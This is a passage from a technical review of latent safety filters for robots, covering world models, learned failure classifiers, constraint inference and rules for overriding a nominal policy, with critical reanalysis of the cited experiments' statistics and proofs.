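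In a simulated task where an arm had to reach around an obstacle, LS3 violated the constraint in 10.2% of training runs, compared with 14.2% for a learner that used Recovery RL. When the robot had to push three blocks without knocking them off course, LS3 violated the constraint more often than the other learner, in 10.7% of runs compared with 5.4%. But LS3 also completed that task more often, in 65% of runs compared with 47%, and Wilcox and colleagues explain that a robot that makes little progress spends less time near the constraint. On a real surgical robot that had to guide a cable past an obstacle, LS3 found a more efficient route than the demonstrator, while the competing methods failed to learn the task.

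The safe set in LS3 is specific to one task with a fixed goal, so the robot has to collect successes again if the task changes. The set also excludes harmless states from which the robot has never finished the task. LS3 has no separate fallback policy, because the same planner pursues the goal and observes the constraints. Nakamura and colleagues separate pursuing the goal from observing the constraints.

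### From recorded runs to a failure classifier

The pipeline starts with runs of mixed quality. The bag dataset has 1,300 trajectories, of which 1,000 are random movements, 150 are safe and 150 end in a spill. Random runs are easy to collect because nobody has to perform the task, and the model can learn from them the effects of actions that a careful operator would never choose.

The team then trains a world model on all the runs. It has two parts:

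encoder: zₜ ~ E( · | ẑₜ, oₜ)

predictor: ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | zₜ, aₜ)

The predictor outputs an expected latent state ẑ before the next observation o arrives, and the encoder corrects it afterward. The symbol ~ means the output may be a random draw from a distribution.

The filter does not depend on a particular type of world model, and the team used two. In simulation they used a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which learns by reconstructing the camera images from a latent state of 512 numbers. It carries a memory of earlier images forward and draws part of each next state at random. For the real arm they used DINO-WM, which takes its latent state from DINOv2, an existing vision network that describes each small patch of an image with a vector. DINO-WM learns only to predict how these vectors change, and it always gives the same prediction for the same input. This is a limitation for a bag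 with hidden contents, because one image can have several possible futures and DINO-WM predicts only one.

Next comes the failure classifier, which serves as the margin function ℓ. Labelling the bag images by hand took about two and a half hours. The classifier then minimises

average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

where δ is a small positive number. A safe image adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches δ, and a failed image adds nothing once its score is at or below −δ. Without δ, a classifier that returned zero for every image would have a perfect loss. Because each group has its own average, a few failed images count as much in total as a large number of safe ones.

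The recursion has to find the states in which a spill has become unavoidable but has not yet happened, because nobody labels those images. Failures also have to be visible in the image to be labeled, so the method suits spills and toppled blocks better than something like a hairline crack. A later section compares this classifier with other ways of learning what counts as failure.

### The safety equation on latent states

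With the latent state in place of the physical one, the discounted safety Bellman equation becomes

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

where E is the average over the next states z′ that the predictor may draw for action a. With DINO-WM the average disappears, because there is only one predicted next state.

An average can hide a rare disaster, as in the earlier example of an action that scores 0.8 despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer who wants more caution can replace the average with a risk measure, such as the mean of only the worst outcomes, or with the lowest value among N sampled next states. With ten samples, at least one is a failure 65% of the time, so the average target for this action falls from 0.8 to about −0.3.

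They set γ to 0.9999. In the earlier worked example, a state from which failure is unavoidable is then misclassified as safe only if it is at least 6,932 steps from failure, or nearly six minutes at the Dubins car's time step. Discounting therefore causes almost no sign errors in tasks this short. However, the contraction alone would need about 23,000 sweeps to cut an initial error tenfold, so it guarantees very little about the speed of learning.

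### Practising in imagination

The critic and the fallback policy learn from imagined runs. Each run starts from a randomly chosen real observation, which the encoder turns into a latent state. An arbitrary vector of 512 numbers may not correspond to any scene the cameras could record, which would make the model's predictions from it meaningless. In the Dubins car experiment, each run stops after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds of driving, because prediction errors would otherwise carry it too far from the training data.

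The value still reflects outcomes more than 25 steps ahead, because the target for the last imagined step includes the critic's estimate for the next state. Training on many short imagined runs can therefore propagate the effect of a distant failure back to earlier states, provided that the recorded observations cover the states in between.

After training, the filter runs on the real arm, where it encodes the latest images and checks the safety value against ε 15 times a second. The handover to the fallback policy is abrupt. In a later test with the bag, Nakamura and colleagues found that this handover prevented spills but also stopped the task policy from lifting the bag. That is one reason for the smoother filters described in a later section.

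### The Dubins car from images

The car experiment is the only one of the three with an exact answer to compare against. The team recorded 2,000 runs with random steering, each ending after 100 steps or when the car left a 2 m by 2 m square. A program labelled each 128 by 128 pixel image using the car's true position. For comparison, the team trained a second filter with the same reinforcement-learning software but gave it the true state, the equations of motion and the exact margin.

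| | Filter with image and heading | Filter with full state |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe states rated safe, as a share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states rated unsafe, as a share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Starts kept safe by the fallback policy | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The F1 score is 2S/(2S + errors), where S is the share of states correctly rated safe and "errors" is the sum of the two shares in the next rows. A perfect filter scores 1. The project page still lists slightly lower figures from an earlier version of the paper, such as 0.982 for the image-based filter.

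F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which makes it a poor measure for a safety filter, where the share of unsafe states passed matters most. About 22% of the tested states are truly unsafe, so the image-based filter passed roughly one unsafe state in 70, while the full-state filter passed one in 20 despite having more information.

The comparison between the full-state and image-based filters does not isolate the effect of the world model, because the filters also had different margins. Nakamura and colleagues argue that any loss of quality must come from the world model, since both filters used the same solver. But the full-state filter learned from a smooth distance, which is only slightly negative when the car grazes the obstacle, so a small error in the network can change the sign of the value. The image-based filter learned from a classifier, whose output jumps from clearly positive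 to clearly negative at the edge. This difference may explain why the image-based filter missed fewer unsafe states.

The last row of the table shows the results for the fallback policy. All 250 starting states were ones from which the exact controller keeps the car out of the obstacle. The image-based policy failed from ten of them and the full-state policy from four, so learning from images made the fallback policy slightly worse at control, even though the monitor was good.

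### A car that has never turned right

Random steering produces data that cover this small problem thoroughly, but real data are rarely so complete. The team therefore repeated the experiment with recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter rated states unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

Suppose the obstacle's centre is 0.9 metres ahead of the car and 0.3 metres to its left. A hard right turn keeps the car at least 0.62 metres from the centre, which gives a safety value of about 0.14. A hard left turn brings it within 0.23 metres, inside the disc. Without the right turn, the car's best option is to drive straight and pass 0.3 metres from the centre, for a value of −0.16. The safety value is the maximum over the available manoeuvres, so removing one can lower it but never raise it. A filter computed with fewer escape manoeuvres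 therefore labels more states unsafe.

This kind of caution is fairly harmless, but it arose because the recordings lacked an escape while still showing plenty of collisions. When collisions are missing instead, the model has not learned what follows a late approach and may predict a harmless future. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained the same kind of filter on 1,000 expert runs that never entered the unsafe set and only 50 random runs. The filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe.

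Actions missing from the training data can also make a filter too optimistic, because the world model may wrongly predict that an untried action, such as the twist of the wrist in the previous section, would avoid failure. This did not happen when right turns were missing from the car's data, but it still could for an arm that moves continuously in six dimensions.

### Blocks in a simulator

The second experiment used the green block wedged between two red ones. The nominal policy was Dreamer, a reinforcement learner that trains in a world model. Although its training penalized toppling a red block, it still did so in 36% of runs. The latent filter, with ε = 0.4, reduced this to 20%.

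The team also retrained SQRL, the failure-probability critic described earlier, inside the same world model so that both methods used the same predictions. One configuration of SQRL toppled blocks in 28% of runs. Another toppled them in 22% but left 70% of the tasks unfinished.

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the filter reduced violations from 18 to 10, and the two versions of SQRL had 14 and 11. The difference between 10 and 11 is too small to show that the filter is safer than the second version of SQRL, so the case for preferring the filter depends on how many tasks each left unfinished. The drop from 18 to 10 is also somewhat uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates, 24% to 50% and 11% to 33%, overlap. A larger test on a related task supports a real but modest effect. Seo and colleagues report that when an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, a filter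 of the same design reduced failures from 41% to 30% over 1,000 starting positions.

A perfect filter would have prevented every failure that was still avoidable when it took over from the task policy. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the failures that remained in simulation to the world model, which sometimes predicts the wrong result for an action, so the value stays positive and the filter allows the unsafe action.

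### The bag of sweets

On the real arm, the nominal policy had learned to pick up the bag by imitating demonstrations. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in most of its 15 runs. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter reduced the number of runs with spills by 63.6%.

The paper's spill rates, 73.4% without the filter and 26.4% with it, are slightly off, because neither is possible with 15 runs. The closest possible results are 11 spills (73.3%) and 4 spills (26.7%). The paper's text also refers to four failures. A drop from 11 to 4 is a 63.6% reduction, whereas the printed percentages would give 64.0%.

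This result is stronger than the one with the blocks. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in fewer than 3% of such experiments. The spill rate with the filter is much less certain, because 4 spills in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 52%.

The filter's benefit also depends on the policy it supervises. A stronger task policy spilled a single Skittle in one run both with and without the filter, so the filter had almost nothing to prevent. A human operator could also use the filter, grasping and moving the bag freely while it corrected motions that would have caused a spill.

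The team tested how well the filter generalised by changing the scene. It still worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a new background, which they attribute to DINOv2's general visual knowledge. However, it failed to prevent spills with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. A vision network can recognise an unfamiliar bag, but its representation may not capture how the wrapper bends or how the contents slide.

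In many of the remaining failures with the original bag, only one or two sweets fell out. Nakamura and colleagues blame these largely on the hidden positions of the sweets. A worse spill occurred when the bag's open end was out of view of both cameras. Labelling more images would not solve this, because the images do not contain the needed information.

Other researchers have since tested the method on a different task. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) retrained it for an arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and replayed recorded throws through the filter. The filter saved many throws that would otherwise have missed, as long as they resembled the training data, but it largely failed when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan.

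In their 2025 paper, Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exact solution of the latent equation would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. The robot would "try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world". Their trained networks only approximate that solution, and they state that the method "currently lacks formal assurances".

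## Learning what counts as failure

A safety critic protects only against the failures that its margin function ℓ scores as negative. If engineers cannot write this function by hand, they can learn it from labels on images, from the behaviour of people who avoid the danger, or from a description a user gives after the filter is trained.

### Labels on images

The bag filter's classifier learned from labelled images. Whoever labels the images decides what counts as failure, and that choice can be arbitrary in borderline cases. In the simulated task with the wedged green block, Nakamura and colleagues counted a red block as fallen once it leaned to within one radian, or 57 degrees, of the table.

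The safety Bellman equation passes label errors on to earlier states. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of safe frames as failures. If the errors were independent, a safe run of 100 frames would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, which would make the run's lowest margin negative. Real errors cluster because neighbouring frames look alike. The fallback policy can often steer around a false failure, but if every route from a state passes through the misjudged scene, that state also counts as unsafe.

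Missing the start of a failure does less harm if the failure lasts. Spilled sweets stay on the table, so a classifier that misses the first frames of a spill can still flag later ones, and the minimum over time includes their scores. Consistent mistakes are worse because later frames don't correct them. If the classifier always scores sweets behind the bag as safe, an actor that maximises the critic's score may learn to spill them there.

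A classifier trained only on spilled sweets does not reliably score a torn bag or an overturned glass. A later section covers failures that the sensors cannot detect.

Engineers can check a classifier by holding back some labelled runs and counting its mistakes on them, but this takes more failures than they usually have. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of spills, they need to test it on 59 separate spills and have it catch every one, and the whole bag dataset contains only 150 spills.

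### Why a classifier makes a poor margin

Even a classifier with no errors gives a filter little help in comparing actions. The hinge loss from the previous section is zero once a score is beyond δ on the correct side, so a network can satisfy it by giving all safe images one score and all failed images another. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle at a distance of one centimetre or one metre. With signed distance in metres as the margin, the two routes have undiscounted values of 0.01 and 1. With the classifier's score as the margin, both might have a value of 0.75, and the value falls only when the car has almost no way left to avoid the obstacle.

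In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues analyse the problem with Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Let L_ℓ be the constant of the margin, L_V that of the discounted safety value, and L_f that of the dynamics, which measures how far one step can pull two neighbouring states apart under the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

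L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

The proof compares the values of two neighbouring states. If the current margin is the smaller term in the safety Bellman equation, the value changes no faster than the margin, which gives L_V ≤ L_ℓ. If the next value is the smaller term, then

L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V

and solving for L_V gives the fraction.

With γ = 0.95 and L_f = 1.04, the factor is 0.05/0.012, or about 4.2. At L_f = 1.06, γL_f is 1.007 and the bound no longer applies. The condition gets stricter as γ rises. At 0.995, the paper's training discount factor, L_f must stay below about 1.005. Even the Dubins car in the experiments exceeds this limit. With steps of 0.1 seconds at 1 metre per second, its L_f is about 1.05 in metres and radians, because two cars with slightly different headings drift apart. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may not hold in a learned latent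 space, and that contact between objects can make L_f large.

The bound also shows only that a smooth margin leads to a smooth value, not that a steep margin must lead to a steep one. Better evidence for the second claim comes from a grid solution for the car, which excludes errors from reinforcement learning. With a classifier as the margin, all the sampled actions had similarly high values, whereas with a smooth margin about half of them scored as less safe.

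### Smoothing the margin with the same labels

To get a smooth margin without asking anyone for distances, Nakamura and colleagues borrow a training loss from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. The loss has three terms:

λ₁ · (average ℓ over failed states − average ℓ over safe states)

\+ λ₂ · average of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)²

\+ λ₃ · hinge loss with δ = 0

Here ẑ is a random point on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and the λs are weights. The first term pushes the scores of the two groups apart. The second, called the gradient penalty, keeps the slope between them close to a small number β, so the margin decreases gradually. Adding a constant to ℓ would change neither term, so the hinge loss is needed to put the zero level at the edge of the failure set.

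On 100 runs of the simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest change in the margin between consecutive frames from 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score rose from 0.981 to 0.991 because there were fewer false alarms, but the smooth margin missed more failures, which is the more dangerous error. It missed about 7% of the failed frames, compared with about 5% for the plain classifier. One likely reason is that a smooth margin is close to zero on more frames, where a small error changes its sign. A margin that is only slightly negative at failure also makes the discounted value more optimistic, as with the grazing collisions described earlier.

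The slope has no physical unit either. A point halfway between the latent states of a full bag and a spilled one may not match any real scene, so a margin of 0.1 does not correspond to a distance from spilling. This may not matter for a filter that only has to rank actions, such as the one described in a later section.

### Features from pre-trained vision networks

A failure classifier needs far fewer labels if it starts from features that a vision network has learned from large image collections. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, trained driving filters on the features of four such networks without changing the networks. On recorded videos of simulated accidents, these filters were competitive with filters that received the exact state.

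In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) then let such filters control simulated robots. They compared frozen networks with fine-tuned ones, whose weights kept changing while the filter learned. The table shows the average number of failure states per episode over 50 episodes. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the frozen network and the second for the fine-tuned one. DINOv2 appears twice because its features can be a single summary vector or a list of about 75,000 numbers describing every image patch. R3M is a network trained on first-person video.

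| Vision features | Humanoid placing an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | Dubins car with two obstacles | Car crossing an area with hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary vector | 1.28 / 0.42 | 4.96 / 0.60 | 48.62 / 30.68 |
| DINOv2, all patches | 3.52 / 4.62 | 9.80 / 2.58 | 57.70 / 35.78 |
| R3M | 1.88 / 0.44 | 8.44 / 7.90 | 73.42 / 48.52 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 |
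| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 comparisons in the study, but it also made some filters very restrictive. In the hazard task, the car always reached its goal without a filter. With a filter, it reached the goal in 44% of episodes using the frozen summary vector and 26% after fine-tuning. Some frozen features, such as R3M in the same task, were worse than no filter.

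Fine-tuning also creates a problem for filters that use a world model, because it changes the encoder and the existing predictor no longer matches the latent states. Engineers must then either retrain the predictor or rely on the critic alone. The better choice depends on the features. In the humanoid task with frozen networks, predicting the next state and then scoring it reduced violations from 3.52 to 1.86 with the DINOv2 patches, but raised them from 1.88 to 8.14 with R3M, whose predicted images were visibly worse.

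A good failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter. Classifiers built on the DINOv2 patches tracked the true distance to failure about as well as any, but filters using the same patches never had the fewest violations. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that such a long vector dilutes the relevant information. But the result reflects the features more than the classifiers, because in the two car tasks the filters learned from the simulator's exact distance and did not use the classifier.

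### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

An expert's detours can reveal failures that nobody has labeled. For example, a driver who goes around a tree when the straight path is shorter probably has a reason. Constraint inference, also called inverse constraint learning, looks for the rule that explains such choices. The usual procedure trains a policy to maximize reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The classifier becomes the new constraint, and the procedure repeats.

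*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the constraint learned from safe demonstrations tends to be the unsafe set, rather than the failure set (here, the positions of the trees), as researchers had commonly assumed. An expert who never crashes also never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The instructions "avoid the trees" and "avoid every state from which you will hit a tree" therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations cannot show which one the expert was following.

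The proof then follows the first round of the procedure. The learner has no constraint yet, and its objective rewards some randomness, so it visits every state. The best classifier between learner and expert is

c(s) = log[ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, the infinite region is exactly the unsafe set.

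Real experts do not visit every safe state, so a harmless corner that no task took them to gets the same score as the inside of a tree. The method therefore forbids unfamiliar scenes, while a labelled classifier scores them unpredictably. Demonstrations of many tasks cover more ground, and the team used about 200 combinations of start and goal. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in this coverage.

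Qadri and colleagues tested two versions of a car that had to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it at speeds of up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version could reverse at a speed of 0.9 and the sluggish one at only 0.1. An exact solver found a larger unsafe set for the sluggish car, and the learned constraints resembled the exact unsafe sets for both. They argue that earlier studies missed the difference between the unsafe set and the failure set because they mostly used agile systems, for which the two are almost the same.

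The difference matters when engineers transfer a constraint from one robot to another. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop, and one that brakes at 5 needs 10 centimetres. A constraint learned from the first robot makes the second start braking 40 centimetres too early. If engineers apply the second robot's constraint to the first as a finished unsafe set, the first robot starts braking 10 centimetres from the obstacle and hits it. They get the correct half metre if they instead treat the constraint as a failure set and solve the safety Bellman equation again for the weaker brakes.

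Qadri and colleagues also expect needless caution when a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot is applied to a sluggish one. This does not follow from their assumption that the sluggish robot's unsafe set contains the other robot's, because the constraint then forbids only states that the sluggish robot has to avoid anyway. As future work, they suggest learning constraints from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. In the braking example, this would still forbid a 10-centimetre band around the obstacle, so the approach needs at least one very agile robot.

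The demonstrator defines failure only implicitly, so a habit can look like a rule. If an expert avoids a wet patch to keep the wheels clean, the robot may learn that water is forbidden. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that these methods need an explicit separation between task and safety objectives, such as a known task reward. The learned constraint is also hard to check. More safe demonstrations can show that it forbids too much along the expert's routes, but showing that it permits something dangerous requires an example of failure.

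### Stopping a robot that looks unsafe

It is easier to recognise a dangerous run than to demonstrate a safe one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show a person runs of an existing policy, possibly in simulation, and ask them to stop any run that becomes unsafe. The method keeps the state at which the person stopped each run. A new state x gets the score

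s(x) = distance to the nearest stopped state − distance to the nearest safe state

and the system gives a warning if the score is at or below a threshold r.

The method sets r by the usual conformal rule, but it scores each stopped state against all the others, so it doesn't need to hold any back. With 25 stopped runs and an accepted miss rate α of 0.2, r is the 21st smallest score. On average, the warning region then contains between 80% and about 88% of future states at which the person would stop the same policy. The smallest miss rate that 25 runs can support is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

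In simulation, the team applied this to a quadcopter whose controller had no information about the obstacles and crashed in 52% of the demonstrations. With 25 crashes as data and α = 0.2, the guarantee allows up to about 10% of all runs to crash without a warning. None of the 50 test runs crashed. Using only the distance to safe states worked poorly, because new starting positions far from the recorded runs set off false alarms. The team also flew a real quadcopter 30 times across six navigation tasks, with a controller that switched to a backup mode when its planned states entered the warning region.

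The guarantee covers missed warnings, but a warning can come as late as the moment when the labeller would have stopped the run. Whether a fallback policy can still help at that point depends on how cautious the labeller is. A labeller who waits for the crash marks the failure set, while one who stops the robot when a crash seems imminent marks something closer to the unsafe set. Feldman and colleagues note that engineers can also shift the labels afterwards by marking the state several steps before each failure.

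Like any conformal guarantee, this one no longer holds if retraining or a filter changes which states the robot visits. A type of failure absent from the demonstrations may lie far from every stopped state and trigger no warning.

### An image of what to avoid

People may also change their minds about what a robot should avoid after its filter is trained. With the system of Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, a user supplies an image of the unwanted outcome, such as chocolates in one part of a table. A small network called the failure projector turns the latent state z of the current scene and the latent state c of the user's image into vectors z̃ and c̃, which keep the features relevant to failure. In the sign convention used here, the margin is

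ℓ(z; c) = κ − cos(z̃, c̃)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A scene counts as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds the cut-off κ. During training, each imagined run uses a random image from the world model's data as its constraint, and the critic and the fallback policy receive that image's latent state as an extra input.

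Conformal calibration sets the similarity cut-off κ using pairs of held-out images that show the same failure. The similarity test then identifies at least a fraction 1 − α of such pairs, on average over constraint images. This guarantee does not cover the learned safety value. The team applies the same cut-off to that value and assumes that its errors are small.

The Dubins car test used 50 constraint images and measured how many of 250 safe starting states the fallback policy kept safe. The fixed-constraint filters were tested with only a single obstacle in the centre.

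| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state, any constraint | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Images, fixed constraint, classifier | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| Images, fixed constraint, similarity | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

AnySafe passed twice as many unsafe states as the filter with a fixed classifier, although Agrawal and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of a filter trained for one constraint. Adapting to new constraints does not seem to be the cause, because the third row shows that replacing the classifier with a graded similarity doubles the misses even when the constraint is fixed. As with the gradient penalty, a smoother margin is somewhat less accurate at the boundary.

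Recognising a failure takes less information than foreseeing it. In another test, the share of starts kept safe fell to 50.4% when the critic and the fallback policy received only the projected vectors. The projector had learned to compare positions and had discarded the car's heading, which is needed to predict whether the car can still turn away from the obstacle but not to tell whether it is already inside.

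Calibration also controls the size of the failure set. When pairs were labelled as matching within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. Despite these averages, the car still ended inside the forbidden region from 8% to 12% of the starts.

The team had a real robot arm replay 30 recorded sweeps that pushed chocolates across a table towards regions shown in different images. With AnySafe, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance in fewer than 2% of cases. AnySafe also reacted to a new region that three separate filters, each trained for one region, missed, even though it lay between two of the regions they were trained for.

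The user chooses the image, but the labels on the training pairs determine what counts as similar to it. For the sweeping task, these labels came from the pixel positions of the objects, so a user who supplied a picture of a crushed chocolate would get a filter that guards the place where the chocolate lay rather than one that prevents crushing. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the system adapts only to images like those in the world model's data and that it needs dense similarity labels, which for the arm meant 300 labelled trajectories.

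### Failures described in words

It is easier to describe a failure in a sentence than to supply a photograph of an accident. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a critic and a fallback policy that take instructions such as "avoid the milk box". Both receive features from π0.5, a general robot policy whose encoder processes camera images, the robot's pose and text together. In two simulated tasks, an arm had to place a block or wipe dirt off a table without touching the named objects. Each cell gives the share of 50 runs with a collision, followed by the share of blocks placed or dirt wiped.

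| Filter | Placing a block | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 100% | 84% / 62% |
| Exact positions, one filter per object | 48% / 62% | 18% / 15% |
| Exact positions, one shared filter | 46% / 60% | 48% / 9% |
| Images and language, one filter per object | 56% / 54% | 58% / 6% |
| Images and language, one shared filter | 46% / 40% | 72% / 6% |

Nearly half of the block-placing runs ended in a collision even when the filter was given the exact position of every object, so understanding the sentence was not the main difficulty in that task. In the wiping task, the language filter prevented few collisions and stopped most of the work.

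The filter responded to the wording. In the block task, when the task controller steered towards an object named in the sentence, the arm touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for an unnamed object. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

In these experiments, language only selected among failure sets that the simulator had already defined by distance. A spill can't be defined that way, so a person or a model still has to judge the images. When Nakamura and colleagues built the bag filter, they suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could take over the labelling. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the other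 images. GPT-5.5 detected 52.8% of the failures, and two models detected none. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also flagged nearly two thirds of the images without a failure.

Some of the misses may have occurred because the test counted any displacement of a named object as a failure, but each question included views from only one moment. In such views, a bottle that has moved five centimetres looks like one that has not. A spill or a toppled block should be easier to judge from one image. An engineer can check this by comparing a model's answers with a person's labels on a few hundred images of the actual task, including failures that are missing from the filter's training data.

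## From a safety value to the action that is executed

Besides a critic, a filter needs an intervention rule, which decides when to override the nominal policy and what to do instead. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid this rule relatively little attention and that most filters use an all-or-nothing version. With the same critic, one rule can let a robot finish a task that another rule would block.

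### Switching to the fallback

Under the simplest rule, the filter predicts the latent state z′ that the nominal action would lead to and compares its value V(z′) with the threshold ε. If V(z′) > ε, the robot executes the nominal action. Otherwise it executes the fallback action.

A filter without a predictor can score the proposed action directly with Q(z, a), which for an exact critic is the smaller of ℓ(z) and V(z′). Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use this kind of filter for a robot arm that heats wax.

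Direct scoring is also much faster. In Nakamura and colleagues' bag task, predicting and scoring 10 actions took 41 milliseconds, 30 actions took 115 milliseconds, and with 50 the graphics card ran out of memory. The critic alone scored 7,600 actions in under 10 milliseconds. A filter that runs 15 times a second has 67 milliseconds per check, so the predictor can handle a single nominal action but not a search over many.

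When the filter has a predictor, the critic only has to evaluate the fallback's own action in the next state. Otherwise, it has to evaluate the nominal action itself, which may not have appeared in its training data.

### Resampling until an action passes

Many learned policies sample actions from a distribution, so a filter can reject an unsafe action and draw another. SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics both work this way. The nominal policy might have chosen the accepted action anyway, which makes it easier for the policy to continue afterwards. If 5% of the policy's actions pass, 100 draws will include at least one that passes 99.4% of the time. The filter still needs a fallback in case the policy never proposes a safe action, and each new draw is another chance for the critic to pass an unsafe one by mistake.

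### The smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition

A barrier filter limits how much safety the robot may give up in one step. Among the actions that satisfy

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α [Q(z, π_safe(z)) − ε]

it picks the one closest to the nominal action. Here π_safe is the fallback policy, so the bracket holds the best available value minus the threshold, and α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

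With ε = 0.1, α = 0.8 and a best available value of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so an action needs a score of at least 0.5. A nominal action that scores 0.35 would pass the switch, which only requires a score above 0.1, but the barrier filter replaces it with the nearest action that scores 0.5. If the value falls as far as the filter allows at every step, the minimum score is 0.42 at the next step and about 0.36 at the one after. After ten such steps the value is still 0.15, whereas under the switch it could fall from 0.6 to just above 0.1 in a single step.

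With α = 0, the rule requires only 0.1. It then intervenes about as late as the switch, but makes the smallest sufficient change instead of handing over to the fallback. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes such a filter.

The version of the rule that uses Q comes from Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*. Earlier barrier filters needed equations of motion to work out where an action would lead. Oh and colleagues observed that Q already contains this information, and they prove two results for an exact safety value with ε = 0. The value is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set, and the filter never runs out of permitted actions. From a state with V ≥ 0, the fallback's action scores V, which is at least αV, so at least one action passes. Any action that passes leads to a state with

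V(s′) ≥ Q(s, a) ≥ αV(s) ≥ 0

and the argument starts again from there.

The paper states the first step, αV ≤ V, for every state, but it fails when V is negative. The same failure occurs when the threshold is positive and V is below it. In the example above, if the best value is 0.05, the rule requires 0.06, which no action can reach. LatentCBF, the latent version of this filter, then uses the fallback, so it acts like a switch in the most dangerous states.

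The proofs do not cover a learned critic, and Oh and colleagues leave its validity to separate verification. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to bounded disturbances. Its filter uses a trained network to estimate the worst disturbance instead of searching for it exactly. The guarantee then covers only disturbance policies close to the trained one, and only if the trained policy is the worst of them.

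In a racing simulator, Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested the original rule with 83 people. Of these, 29 drove with the barrier filter, 29 with a switch that used the same critic and 25 without help. The barrier filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switch, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305). Drivers with the barrier filter felt more in control and found the ride smoother. They also left the track and collided less often than drivers with the switch, but these differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the barrier rule mainly as a more comfortable way to intervene.

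### Checking a whole sequence of actions

Many robot policies output a block of actions from a single observation. Model-predictive shielding runs the block through the world model before the robot executes it. Kim and colleagues' version needs no critic or learned fallback. Its failure classifier gives each predicted state a probability of failure. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot executes the block. Otherwise, it follows a backup plan that the designer prepared.

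However, the check stops at the end of the block, so a sequence passes if nothing has spilled by then, even if the sweets are sliding towards the opening in the last state. One remedy is to include the backup in the prediction. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, describes a method called gatekeeper, which searches for the longest time the nominal policy can run and still be followed by a safe switch to the backup. If that time is above zero, the nominal policy continues. A designer who has a critic could instead require the last predicted state to have a value above ε, so that the critic accounts for what happens after the block.

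A check that depends on a single backup can also be too strict. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that such filters restrict the nominal policy when the backup is unsuitable, even if the nominal plan is safe. Its method therefore tests several backups in parallel, including the nominal policy.

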